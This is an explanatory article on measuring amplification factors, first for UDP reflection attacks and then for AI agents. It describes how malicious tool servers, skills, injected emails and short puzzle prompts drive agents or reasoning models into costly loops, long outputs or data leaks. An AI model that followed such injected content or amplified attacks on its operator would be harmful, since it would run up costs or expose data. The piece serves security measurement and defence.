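# Measuring How Much One Adversarial Input Can Trigger in an AI Agent: Amplification Factors Adapted from Denial-of-Service Research

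## Reflection, amplification and AI agents

An amplification factor is what an attack causes divided by a stated reference quantity, usually what the attacker put in. Network researchers use it to rate denial-of-service attacks, which make a website or network unavailable by giving it more work than it can handle. In an attack with a factor of 50, the victim receives 50 bytes for each byte the attacker sends. More recently, security researchers have begun to apply the measure to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps and uses outside tools. A single malicious input can set off many further steps, and somebody pays for each one or bears its effects.

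Agents inherit the vocabulary of the network case, and part of it fits them badly.

### A network reflection attack, step by step

Data travels over the internet in packets, and every packet carries a sender's address, rather like the back of an envelope. Under the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which many basic internet services use, nothing checks that the address is genuine. CISA's *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks*, an alert that the US government first issued in 2014, describes the attack that this makes possible:

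1. The attacker writes a short request to a public server and puts the victim's address in the place of the sender's.
2. The server, which has no means of spotting the forgery, answers as it would answer anyone.
3. The answer goes to the forged address, so it lands on the victim, who never asked for anything.
4. If the answer is longer than the request, the victim receives more data than the attacker sent.

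One such exchange does no harm, so attackers use thousands of servers at once, until the responses fill the victim's connection and ordinary traffic no longer gets through. They often use the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses. *Amplification and DRDoS Attack Defense* (Ryba, Orlinski and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a 60-byte DNS request that produces a 512-byte response, about eight and a half times its size. In March 2013, attackers used more than 30,000 DNS servers to attack Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks senders of spam, and the traffic peaked at an estimated 300 gigabits per second.

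Those four steps involve two separate things, reflection and amplification. In reflection, a third party delivers the attack. MITRE ATT&CK's *Network Denial of Service* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, calls the server in the middle a reflector. Reflection hides the attacker, since the victim sees only the servers' addresses, and it makes the traffic arrive from many places at once. In amplification, the effect exceeds the input.

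Reflection and amplification can each occur without the other. *Amplification Hell* (Rossow, 2014), whose figures CISA uses, left out a few protocols because Rossow found no way to make their responses larger than the requests. An attacker could still reflect traffic off them. Rossow's bandwidth amplification factor compares the bytes that reach the victim with the bytes the attacker sent, so it doesn't measure how well the attack hides the attacker.

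In amplification without reflection, the attacker sends a request that makes the amplifier produce a huge response, and the victim is the amplifier itself or its network link. Ryba and colleagues describe "fork loops" in internet telephony, where two relay servers pass a request back and forth and generate at least one extra copy on every pass. In principle the pair could exchange 2<sup>70</sup> duplicates, a theoretical ceiling that would take about 37 million years to reach at a million messages a second. The loop keeps both servers too busy to handle anyone's calls, but it doesn't flood a third party.

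A reflector is a third-party system that sends traffic or takes actions against a victim on the attacker's behalf. An amplifier is a system whose response is larger than the input that triggered it. Writers on network security often call any intermediary server an "amplifier", which matters little when the same machine both reflects and amplifies. For AI agents, it is more useful to keep the two terms separate.

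### The loop inside an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes most such systems as passive and contrasts them with agents, which plan, remember and act through tools. Most of the difference comes from a loop around the model, run by software called the host.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The host combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into a single input. The model processes this input as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and providers bill by the token. If the work is finished, the model writes a message to the user and the loop ends. Otherwise it requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder or running a search. The model cannot run tools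 itself, so the host makes the call, appends the result to the previous input, and sends everything back to the model. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user once.

In this design the model keeps nothing between calls, so the tenth input must contain everything the tenth call depends on. Suppose the first input has 1,000 tokens and each tool result adds 500. The tenth input has 5,500 tokens, but the model has processed 32,500 tokens across the ten calls, because it reprocesses the earlier material each time. With results of a steady size, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Two techniques reduce this work in practice, and Codex uses both. With caching, providers can reuse earlier computation when the start of an input has not changed. A host can also replace a long history with a shorter version once it passes some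 limit.

Many of the tools come from third parties. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to them, so a developer who puts a weather service behind an MCP server can offer it to any agent that supports the standard. According to the *Architecture* section of the MCP specification (2026), the host runs the clients that talk to these servers, each request to a server is self-contained, and the full conversation stays with the host. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Billable State* that the host therefore decides whether a tool's result goes into the next input, and in what form.

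An attacker can also reach an agent through a tool result. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to make the model misbehave. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in something the agent reads while it works, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. Chhabra and colleagues point out that the attacker is then whoever owns or supplies that material, and the user may be innocent. They cite EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed in mid-2025, in which an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

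Denial-of-wallet attacks aim to run up the victim's bill, rather than steal data as EchoLeak did. The term comes from cloud computing, where customers pay by use, and it covers attacks that make the victim pay for resources instead of, or before, making a service unavailable. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of security risks for applications built on language models, describes an attacker who starts a very large number of operations. This doesn't require amplification, since the attacker could send a million cheap requests. The 2026 edition of the list moved the entry from tenth place to sixth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, the new text concerns attackers who trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves", which is effectively amplification.

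An attacker can also cause denial of wallet without hijacking the agent, which goes on doing what its user asked. Zhang and colleagues observe that a tool result can be correctly formatted, relevant to the task and within content rules but still expensive, because the host keeps it and the provider charges for it again on every later call.

### Who plays which part

The roles in the two settings line up as follows.

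| Role | Network reflection attack | Attack on an agent's running costs | Agent turned on an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Sender of the forged requests | Whoever controls a tool or document the agent reads | Whoever controls the agent's input |
| Amplifier | Public server with long answers | The agent: host and model in a loop | The agent, if it sends out more than came in |
| Reflector | The same public server | None | The agent |
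| Victim | Owner of the forged address | Operator, provider or other users | The outside person or website |
| What grows | Bytes or packets | Tokens, time, money | Requests or other actions |

The attacker in the agent setting may never contact the agent. In the attack described in *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls one tool server. The attack starts when an ordinary user gives the agent an ordinary task and the agent picks that server's tool. The agent then makes a long series of calls where a short exchange would have been enough, but usually still gives the right answer.

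An attack on an AI agent has no equivalent of the forged address. A network attacker needs to forge the address because replies normally go back to whoever sent the request. With an agent, the host calls the model on the operator's account, and the provider charges that account no matter who wrote the text that prolonged the work.

Who the victim is depends on the contract as much as on the attack. Zhang and colleagues have in mind an operator who pays by the token and so loses money. The provider is paid for the extra work in that case, but would probably bear the loss under a flat monthly fee. A runaway task also leaves the processor with less capacity for other work, so Zhou and colleagues measured energy use, the GPU memory the attack took up, and the speed of a harmless workload running alongside it, which represents other users of the same machine. The victim may also be a third party,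 such as the owner of a website that an automated system visits repeatedly, which a flaw in ChatGPT's web crawler made possible.

An agent is a reflector only when there is an outside victim, and most published agent studies have none. Researchers give the agent a malicious tool or document, then count the tokens, minutes or dollars that the agent's own side spends. These experiments show amplification without reflection, because the amplifier is also the victim. Among network attacks, they most resemble the fork loop, in which two servers exhaust each other, and are much less like the flood that hit Spamhaus.

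An amplification factor of several hundred for an agent's token bill is not evidence that the same agent could send several hundred requests to a third party. The agent would need a tool that can reach the third party and a host that lets all the calls through.

The operator of an AI agent probably has more reason to fix the problem than the owner of a misused DNS server, who may hardly notice the extra traffic because it harms somebody else. An operator whose agent runs up costs will see them on the next invoice at the latest. The operator can also keep the trace, which is the full record of a run with its model calls, tool calls, outputs, cost and time, and use it to find out where the money went.

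### What a success rate leaves out

The standard measure in research on attacks against agents is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers 86 papers on threats to agents, 66 of which report this rate or an equivalent score as their main result. The measure suits attacks whose goal is a single event that either happens or does not, such as the agent giving away a password.

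*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tests agents against attempts to trick them out of money and information. It reports the amount lost as well as the success rate, because pass/fail scoring counts a ¥50 loss the same as a ¥40,000 loss.

The results of Zhou and colleagues show the same gap on a larger scale. Across six models and two collections of tasks, their attack succeeded nearly as often as the agents completed the tasks without an attack, so the cases look much alike by success rate. But the increase in output tokens ranged from about 66-fold to about 658-fold, a tenfold difference in what the operator would pay for.

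Researchers can make a success rate partly reflect the size of an attack's effect by setting a threshold. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents that analyse databases, counts a resource-draining attack as a success when it uses more than five times the tokens or time of a normal run. This cutoff is defensible, and the study also tries others, but a success rate based on any single cutoff doesn't show how far attacks exceed it. With the fivefold cutoff, a sixfold increase counts the same as a six-hundredfold one.

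An operator who ranks attacks by success rate alone may fix the wrong one first. In a hypothetical case, one attack works nine times in ten and triples the cost of a task, while another works one time in ten and multiplies the cost by 500. If failed attempts cost no more than a normal run, the first attack raises the average cost of a task to 2.8 times the usual amount, and the second raises it to about 51 times.

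Attack success rates are hard to compare across studies. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, found that 13 of 44 works calculate their own attack success rate, using different units and conditions for success. It recommends that researchers state whether they are counting messages, runs or something else. Amplification factors need the same care, because a factor of 100 could be relative to the text the attacker wrote, the first input the host assembled or a baseline run of the same task without the attack. These three choices can give very different numbers for the same incident.

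## How network researchers calculate an amplification factor

In 2014, Rossow defined two amplification ratios for network attacks, one in bytes and one in packets. Both use the amount the attacker sends to the amplifier as the reference quantity.

BAF = payload bytes from amplifier to victim ÷ payload bytes from attacker to amplifier

PAF = packets from amplifier to victim ÷ packets from attacker to amplifier

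The payload is the content of a message without its headers, the addresses and other labels that a network adds to deliver it. If a server answers a one-packet query of 60 payload bytes with 3,000 payload bytes spread over three packets, the BAF is 50 and the PAF is 3.

Rossow needed both measures because bytes and packets strain different equipment. Bytes fill a network link, but routers and firewalls process packets one at a time, and a high enough packet rate can overwhelm them, according to lecture notes from Rutgers University. A protocol can also score high on one measure and low on the other. SSDP, which household devices use to find each other on a network, had an average BAF of about 31 in his tests but the highest PAF of any protocol, 9.9, because a device sends a separate packet for each service it offers. CharGen, an old protocol that only returns random characters, had a BAF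 of about 359 and a PAF of 1.

### How Rossow tested the protocols

Rossow examined 14 protocols that run over UDP, including those used by internet services, file-sharing networks, online games and three botnets (networks of infected computers). He excluded protocols that run over TCP, the other main way of sending data, because TCP requires both sides to exchange short messages before sending data, and a sender with a forged address cannot complete that exchange.

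For each protocol, he first looked for the request that produced the largest response relative to its own size. He read the published standards, the source code of popular programs and the game companies' documentation, and reverse-engineered the botnets' software to see which messages it accepted. To find servers to test, he scanned a random sample of a million addresses for ordinary internet services and queried members of the file-sharing networks and botnets for lists of other members. He then sent the chosen request to all the servers and measured the average length of their responses. This test needs no victim, since a server's response is the same length whoever receives it.

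The length of the answers varied widely between servers. The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which keeps computers' clocks correct, had a debugging feature that returned a list of the server's recent clients, so servers with more recent clients gave longer answers. Rossow published average amplification factors for all amplifiers, the worst half and the worst tenth, because an attacker can run the same test and then use only the servers with the longest answers. For NTP, the averages were 556.9, 1,083.2 and 4,670. For Sality, one of the botnets, they were 37.3, 37.9 and 38.4, because most of the infected machines held the same list and gave nearly the same answer.

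The NTP request had 8 payload bytes, and a full answer had 100 packets of 440 payload bytes each. A correctly working server could therefore reach a bandwidth amplification factor (BAF) of at most 44,000 ÷ 8, or 5,500. The worst tenth of servers came within about 15 per cent of that limit.

Some of the averages are reported more precisely than the data justify. The CharGen figure comes from only 34 servers, too few for Rossow to give separate figures for the worst ones. Their most common response was 74 bytes long, and a few responses of up to 1,472 bytes helped raise the average to 358.8. The BAF also depends on the length of the request. CharGen servers respond to a message of any length, so Rossow sent a single byte, which makes the BAF equal to the average response length in bytes. A ten-byte request would have given a BAF of about 36. Sending one byte was realistic, though, because he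 later observed other people scanning for CharGen servers with one-byte messages.

The DNS results depend on which servers were included in the average. Rossow measured average amplification factors of 28.7 for open resolvers, which look up names for anyone who asks, and 54.6 for authoritative name servers, which hold the official records for a domain. He had expected open resolvers to amplify more, because an attacker can have them fetch a record made especially long, but many of them cut their answers off at 512 bytes. The average for name servers also included only the small minority he found that add digital signatures to their records, which make answers longer.

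### Which bytes to count

Rossow left headers out so that his results would stay valid if the layers around the payload changed, as they do when a network moves from IPv4 to the newer IPv6, which has longer headers. A year later, Ryba and colleagues, including Rossow, defined an amplification factor that counts all headers and any padding on both sides of the ratio. They note the difference but still use Rossow's earlier figures to compare protocols.

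The choice makes a large difference even in a simple case. Suppose the 60-byte query and the 3,000-byte answer travel over Ethernet, the usual technology for wired networks, with IPv4 addresses. The answer is too long for one packet, so the network splits it into three.

| What is counted | Query | Answer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload only (BAF as Rossow defines it) | 60 bytes | 3,000 bytes | 50 |
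| Payload with UDP, IP and Ethernet headers | 102 bytes | 3,110 bytes | 30.5 |
| The same, with Ethernet's 4-byte checksum on each packet | 106 bytes | 3,122 bytes | 29.5 |
| The same, with the start signal and pause around each packet | 126 bytes | 3,182 bytes | 25.3 |
| Packets (PAF) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Headers lower the factor here because they make up a much larger part of the query than of the answer. More generally, if every packet carries the same number of header bytes, the factor with headers is a weighted average of the BAF and the PAF:

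factor with headers = (query payload × BAF + header bytes × PAF) ÷ (query payload + header bytes)

The result is close to the BAF for long queries and falls most of the way to the PAF for very short ones. CharGen is the extreme case, because a request with one byte of payload is nearly all header, and Ethernet also pads short packets up to a minimum size. Under the rule of Ryba and colleagues, Rossow's BAF of 358.8 for CharGen drops to between 6 and 7. CharGen has the second-highest average BAF of the protocols Rossow tested, but it would rank near the bottom if he had counted whole packets.

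Published amplification factors for NTP also vary with the method of calculation. A full answer of 100 packets is 5,500 times the size of the request by Rossow's count. *Grey Rhino Warning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of amplifiers on the IPv6 internet, includes headers and gives 717 for the same exchange. *Understanding and mitigating NTP-based DDoS attacks*, by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites against such attacks, gives 206. Cloudflare calculated that figure for a full client list after testing a server with a short one, which returned 19 times as much data as it received.

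Nearly all of the gap between 5,500 and 206 comes from the length of the request. Rossow used a short form with 8 bytes of payload. Cloudflare's request packet was 234 bytes long, which leaves about 192 bytes of payload if the total includes the usual headers. Counting only payload, Cloudflare's exchange would have a factor of about 229. Including the headers lowers it to 206.

The right rule depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether an attack will fill a link has to count headers, because they use capacity too. Rossow's rule gives a figure that doesn't change with the underlying network, but it exaggerates the danger of protocols with tiny requests. A factor can mislead when it is quoted without its rule. The notes from Rutgers University define the factor as response size divided by request size but don't specify which bytes to count. Their table also lists an average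 of about 556 for NTP beside a maximum of 51,200 for another protocol.

### Attacks bought from booters

Rossow's averages describe servers he found by searching. Attackers may use a different selection, so Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, paid for attacks on themselves. A booter is a website that carries out denial-of-service attacks for subscribers. They chose 15 booters for their good reviews on underground forums and bought a one-month subscription to each, spending less than $140 in total. In December 2014 and January 2015, they ordered attacks on their own server, which had a dedicated one-gigabit-per-second connection, and recorded the traffic that arrived. At first they ran each type of attack for an hour, in ten-minute pieces. They shortened later attacks after finding that the first one revealed almost all the amplifiers a booter used.

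Hu and colleagues also tested the full attack path using two machines they controlled, one in China and one in Canada. They sent requests from one machine with the second machine's address as the source, and recorded the responses that arrived at the second. To limit disruption to real networks, they reported factors only for a selection of effective amplifiers.

| Protocol | Rossow, all amplifiers | Rossow, worst tenth | Karami and colleagues, average | Hu and colleagues, average |
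|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | 556.9 | 4,670 | 603 | 665.4 |
| CharGen | 358.8 | – | 63 | – |
| DNS (open resolvers for Rossow) | 28.7 | 64.1 | 30 | 32.5 |
| SSDP | 30.8 | 75.9 | 26 | – |
| SNMP version 2 | 6.3 | 11.3 | – | 115.3 |
| Bytes counted | Payload | Payload | Not stated | With headers |

The similarity of the three NTP figures (557, 603 and 665), which three teams measured over more than ten years, is mostly a coincidence. The average NTP request in the IPv6 study was a 70-byte packet, including 62 bytes of headers. With headers removed from both requests and responses, the 665 becomes about 5,100, roughly nine times Rossow's average for all amplifiers and a little above his average for the worst tenth. A figure that high makes sense for a study that reported on selected amplifiers. One server in the study answered a single request with 595 packets, although the protocol should limit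 the answer to 100. Its amplification factor was 4,267 with headers and would be nearly 33,000 without them.

The booters' 603 is harder to interpret because Karami and colleagues didn't say whether their averages counted only payload or headers too. A recording made at the victim's end contains only the answers, so researchers who use one must also learn or assume the size of the requests. If Karami and colleagues counted only payload, the booters were using fairly ordinary NTP servers. If they included headers, Rossow's comparable averages would be less than 100 for all amplifiers and between 650 and 820 for the worst tenth, which would put the booters' servers among the strongest he had seen. So we can't tell from the table whether booters chose the strongest amplifiers, even though that possibility was the reason for publishing the worst-tenth figures.

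For DNS and SSDP, the average amplification factors of the purchased attacks were within about a sixth of Rossow's. Only CharGen clearly differed. If the booters also sent one-byte requests and Karami and colleagues counted payload, an average factor of 63 would mean an average answer of 63 bytes, close to the 74 bytes that Rossow saw most often. His higher average may then be largely due to a few servers, in a sample of 34, that sent much longer answers.

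Published factors for SNMP, which administrators use to monitor network equipment, also differ, in this case because Hu and colleagues used a form of the request that brought back much longer answers. A factor depends on the request as well as the protocol, so Rossow listed the type of request beside each of his results.

### Traffic that arrives in pulses

BAF compares totals, so it is the same whether the answers arrive over an hour or in a tenth of a second. The timing can matter a great deal to the victim, because a short burst can overflow the memory in which a router holds waiting packets. Ordinary connections then lose data and slow down, even if the average traffic is low.

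The peak load on a victim can exceed k × ψ, where ψ is the attacker's sending rate in bytes per second and k is the amplification factor of the servers that receive the attacker's traffic. Rasti, Murthy and colleagues showed this in *Temporal Lensing and its Application in Pulsing Denial-of-Service Attacks*. Packets sent one after another can arrive together if the earlier ones take a slower route. In their illustration, one packet leaves 70 milliseconds before another, takes 110 milliseconds instead of 40, and reaches the victim at the same moment. In their experiments, the peak at the victim was more than ten times the attacker's own sending rate, without any amplification. Rasti and colleagues call this concentration, since no extra traffic is created.

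Other researchers have used the term more loosely. *DNSBomb* (Li, 2024) presented an attack in which DNS resolvers collect queries over several seconds and release the answers almost at once. In the results, "BAF" is the rate of traffic at the victim divided by the rate at the attacker. For the resolver program Unbound, 140.6 kilobits per second became 2.9 gigabits per second, a factor of 21,881. For BIND, another widely used program, the factor was 674. These factors aren't comparable to Rossow's because he divided total traffic, not rates.

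BIND's developers, the Internet Systems Consortium, reached a very different verdict. ISC's *Rate Limits in BIND 9 Effective vs. DNSBomb Vulnerability* puts the packet amplification factor at 1 with recommended settings, meaning none at all. Both results can be correct. In ISC's worst case, an attacker sends 1,000 queries over ten seconds and the resolver then releases 1,000 answers of 1,232 bytes. Suppose that each query has 60 bytes of payload and that all the answers arrive within a tenth of a second:

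- In packets, the factor is 1,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1.
- In total bytes, it is 1,232,000 ÷ 60,000, or about 20.5.
- In bytes per second, with the peak measured over that tenth of a second, it is 12,320,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 2,050.

The last figure is the byte ratio multiplied by 100, because the sending took 100 times as long as the arrival. It also depends on the interval over which the researcher measures the peak. Averaged over a full second, the same burst gives a factor of about 205. A peak-based factor is therefore incomplete without its measurement interval. Bushart's *Optimizing Recurrent Pulsing Attacks using Application-Layer Amplification of Open DNS Resolvers* specifies what it compares, reporting pulses 14 times as high as the attacker's average bandwidth.

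The general formula that Hu and colleagues quote has a separate term for timing, the time used for the queries divided by the time used for the responses. Separating the gain from timing from the gain in size is clearer than combining them in one number. The formula also multiplies by the number of amplifiers, which needs care because an attacker who queries a thousand amplifiers normally has to send a thousand queries, so the reference quantity grows as well. In their own calculations, Hu and colleagues leave out the timing term and assume a single amplifier.

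ISC accepts that the bandwidth factor may be high under ideal conditions, but its main objection is that BIND limits the size of the attack. By default, BIND holds at most 1,000 unanswered requests and drops the oldest when more arrive, so an attacker who sends 100,000 queries gets no bigger a burst than one who sends 1,000. ISC puts that burst at up to 12 megabytes, though 1,000 answers of 1,232 bytes total only 1.2 megabytes. Under either figure, a ratio measured in a small test would overstate what a larger attack could do, so researchers need to report the absolute size of the burst as well.

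### Loops between servers

Some responses never end, so a byte ratio can't be calculated for them. Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024), in *Loopy Hell(ow)*, studied pairs of servers that answer each other's error messages with further error messages. An attacker can start the exchange with one packet that has a forged address, and it continues without the attacker sending anything more. Routers normally stop packets from circulating forever by lowering a counter in each packet by one and discarding the packet when the counter reaches zero. This doesn't stop the exchange, because each reply is a new packet with a new counter.

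Pan and colleagues call such loops "almost infinitely-amplifying" because the factor keeps growing as long as the loop runs. If two servers together exchange 100 packets per second, each as long as the packet that started the loop, the factor is 6,000 after a minute, 360,000 after an hour and 8.64 million after a day. None of these values describes the servers better than the others, because they differ only in how long the loop was observed. In practice, a restart would end the exchange, as would a single lost packet in the simplest kind of loop.

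The fork loops in internet telephony are harder to measure because the number of messages grows on every pass. If it doubles each time, there are about a thousand messages after ten passes and a million after twenty, so the result depends heavily on how long the loop is observed. Ryba and colleagues note that the researchers who described fork loops defined amplification by whether the number of messages can grow arbitrarily large, and ignored the size of the messages. That definition excludes ordinary DNS attacks, in which each query produces one large answer.

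Rossow's formula is also hard to apply to a loop. It counts bytes sent from amplifier to victim, but in a loop each server is both, and the network link between them is a victim too. To calculate a factor, a researcher has to decide whether to count traffic in one direction or both, and set a time window in advance. A rate, such as 100 packets per second, is often more useful because it doesn't depend on how long the loop has been running.

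Pan and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only whether two servers would keep replying to each other in a loop. They sent servers a few messages that ought to get no answer, grouped the replies by meaning, and predicted which pairs of servers would loop. Then they took a random sample of the predicted pairs and relayed messages between the servers in each pair through a computer they controlled, which limited the rate. A pair counted as a loop if enough messages went back and forth. For DNS, NTP and a simple file-transfer protocol, they estimate from the sample that about 88 per cent of the predicted pairs do loop. The rate limit protected the servers but prevented the experiment from measuring how much traffic an unrestricted loop would produce.

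## Defining the ratio for an agent

Rossow's ratio divides the bytes a victim receives by the bytes a network attacker sends. Attacks on agents have no such obvious numerator or denominator. A researcher may count output tokens, input tokens, money, time, energy or tool calls in the numerator. For the denominator, researchers have used the text the attacker sent, the first input the host gives the model, and a baseline run, which is the same task without the attack. All the combinations are legitimate amplification factors, but two of them can differ nearly a hundredfold for the same session.

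### One session, three factors

The host resends earlier material with every call, so the total input grows much faster than the number of calls. Suppose the first input has P tokens, each tool result adds T tokens, and the host keeps every result in full. Zhang and colleagues give the total for N calls as:

total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

The first term covers the opening input, which the model processes N times. The second term covers the tool results. The model processes the first result N − 1 times, the next N − 2 times, and so on down to the last, which it processes once, for a total of N(N − 1)/2. Doubling the number of calls therefore roughly quadruples this part of the work. The formula leaves out the model's own messages, which usually stay in the history too, and it stops applying once a host shortens the history.

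With ten calls, P = 1,000 and T = 500, the agent processes 32,500 tokens in total, of which 22,500 are tool results. Suppose that a malicious tool supplied all nine results, totaling 4,500 tokens, and that the agent would normally finish the task in two calls. The baseline run would process 1,000 + 1,500 = 2,500 tokens. The table gives the three factors for this session and for a second one whose first input is 50 tokens long.

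| | P = 1,000 | P = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Total input processed | 32,500 tokens | 23,000 tokens |
| Divided by the first input | 32.5 | 460 |
| Divided by a two-call baseline run | 13 | 38.3 |
| Divided by the tokens the attacker supplied | 7.2 | 5.1 |

The second session costs the operator almost a third less, but its factor against the first input is 14 times as high. The factor against the baseline run also rises, while the factor against the attacker's text falls. An evaluator couldn't tell from the factors alone which session did more damage.

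A published amplification factor needs its denominator and an absolute amount beside it, as in "32,500 input tokens, 13 times a two-call baseline run." Without these, "an amplification factor of 460" could describe a session that costs less than a cent.

### Comparing with a baseline run

Operators mostly want to know how much more than usual a task will cost them, and for that they need a baseline run. Zhou and colleagues make this comparison for output tokens, the ones the model writes:

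output-token ratio = output tokens per query under attack ÷ output tokens per query without the attack

Both quantities are averages over a collection of tasks. The largest factor, 658, is 57,255 tokens divided by 87. The smallest, about 66, is 85,037 divided by 1,298, although the model wrote almost 50% more tokens in that case.

The same pattern holds across the 12 combinations of model and task collection. Average output under attack ranged from 57,255 to 90,298 tokens, while the baselines ranged from 87 to 1,298. The factors vary tenfold mostly because the baselines differ, since the number of output tokens the operator pays for under attack varies much less.

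The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues used requests that need only one tool, so the baselines are very short. On a long programming job that normally takes 100,000 output tokens, an extra 57,000 would give a factor of less than 1.6.

Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SkillBloat*, count input and output tokens together. They study skills, packages of instructions and scripts that a programming agent loads for a particular kind of task. For each task, they ran the agent three times with the original skill and took the average as the baseline:

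total-token ratio = input and output tokens with the malicious skill ÷ mean input and output tokens of three runs with the original skill

A baseline run is a fair reference only if the agent finishes the task. An agent that gives up early may use few tokens, which lowers the baseline and raises the factor. In Zheng and Chen's tests, agents completed between 76 and 94 per cent of the tasks with the original skill, and the formula doesn't distinguish finished runs from unfinished ones. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in one comparison by using only sessions in which the agent completed the task.

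Researchers also combine results across tasks in different ways. Zhou and colleagues divide the average token count under attack by the average without it, so tasks that use many tokens count for more. Zheng and Chen calculate a factor for each of 50 tasks and then average the factors. Suppose an attack raises one task from 100 tokens to 10,000 and another from 1,000 to 10,000. The average of the two factors (100 and 10) is 55, but the ratio of the averages is about 18. A few extreme tasks can also pull up an average of factors. For GPT-5.4 Mini, Zheng and Chen's mean is 10.1 and their median is 6.1.

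### Comparing with the first input

Zhang and colleagues cite Rossow's work as a model for their Cost Amplification Factor (CAF), which divides all the input in a session by the input of its first call:

CAF = (p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>N</sub>) ÷ p<sub>1</sub>

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the number of input tokens in the first call, p<sub>2</sub> the number in the second, and so on. CAF shows how much a session has grown relative to its starting point. An investigator can calculate it from a single trace, which helps after a real incident, when nobody has a record of the same task without the attack.

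The drawback is that any long session has a high CAF, whether or not anyone attacked it. In harmless sessions, the median CAF ranged from 1 for one family of models to 55 for another. For Llama 3.3, the median was about 42 in harmless sessions and about 40 under the simplest attack, so a CAF of 40 does not by itself indicate an attack.

The ratio depends heavily on the denominator. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran 40 sessions on two providers' models, some with attacks and some without, and calculated what each session cost. The attacked sessions cost 16 to 37 times as much as the first input, but only 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as harmless sessions on the same model, so some attacks cost less than ordinary work. The higher ratios therefore come almost entirely from the normal cost of a session with several calls. All 40 sessions had the same four turns and four tool calls,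 so the attacks could not prolong the task.

The first input doesn't measure the attacker's contribution either, because it includes the host's standing instructions. An operator who lengthens those instructions lowers the CAF of every later attack but pays slightly more for each one. Zhang and colleagues began their sessions with a message of only 2 to 10 tokens, which probably contributed to their highest CAF, 14,293. The most expensive session they priced cost $3.40.

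### Comparing with what the attacker sent

The closest relative of Rossow's ratio comes from research on single requests, without an agent's loop. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, study reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. An attacker sends a short puzzle and the model produces a very long chain of reasoning. Their ratio is:

amplification ratio = (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ prompt tokens

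Liu and colleagues compare their ratio to the one in DNS attacks, where a small query leads to a large response. A ratio of 100 means that a 100-token prompt leads to 10,000 tokens of output. At one point they describe the ratio as an increase over a benign baseline, but their formula divides output length by prompt length. Their shortest prompts have a ratio of 287 but produce only about 6.3 times as many tokens as ordinary questions do, averaged over two sets. The ordinary questions have ratios of 25 and 36, because people often ask short questions that need long answers.

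Dividing by prompt length also favors short prompts, even when they cost the provider less. Prompts averaging about 60 tokens led to 17,096 tokens of output, a ratio of 287, while prompts averaging about 180 tokens led to 18,759, a ratio of 104.

Liu and colleagues have a separate formula for the provider's cost, which in its simplest form is a fixed amount per token:

cost of a request ≈ κ × (prompt tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

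The factor κ covers computing time, energy and overheads. The paper argues that a higher amplification ratio means a higher cost, that shorter prompts have higher ratios, and that the shortest effective prompts are therefore the most expensive for the provider. But a higher ratio reliably means a higher cost only when the prompts are the same length. Suppose the provider stops every response at 8,000 tokens. A 100-token prompt that reaches this limit has a ratio of 80, and a 50-token prompt has a ratio of 160. The provider processes 8,100 tokens for the first and 8,050 for the second, so the prompt with double the ratio is slightly cheaper. The shortest effective prompts are the most expensive in another case the paper considers, where the response can fill all the space the prompt leaves free, because generating tokens costs more than reading them.

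It's also doubtful that prompt tokens are the right denominator. A network attacker has limited bandwidth, so the traffic gained per byte sent determines how large the attack can get. The attackers that Liu and colleagues describe pay a flat subscription and can send only a limited number of messages. For them, output per message would be the better equivalent, and the length of each message hardly matters.

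The attacker's text is even harder to count with agents. An attacker writes a malicious skill once, and every agent that loads it processes the same text again. An evaluator could count the skill's length in the denominator once per session, or once for all the sessions it affects. The second choice gives a factor that grows with the number of victims.

### What to count

Zhou and colleagues count output tokens because these usually account for most of the fees and computing load, and they treat growth in input as a side effect. Their count suits an attack that makes the model write at length, but it would miss most of the cost when a tool returns long results and the model writes very little. CAF can miss output instead, because it counts a model's message only if the message becomes input to a later call. Zheng and Chen's total includes both input and output but weights all tokens equally,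 although providers usually charge more for output.

A sum of money takes account of the price difference. Zhang and colleagues define listed-price exposure as the cost of all calls up to a given point:

exposure = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

This is a dollar amount, so it has no denominator, but an evaluator can divide it by the cost of a baseline run to get a ratio. Zheng and Chen report that the cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41, a factor of about 26.

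The exposure formula applies the full price to every input token, which can overstate the bill when the provider discounts cached input. Zhang and colleagues account for caching in a separate calculation. For Mistral Small 4, they use prices per million tokens of 15 cents for new input, 1.5 cents for cached input and 60 cents for output. They use the same prices for an open-weight OpenAI model from the provider Groq, except that cached input costs 7.5 cents.

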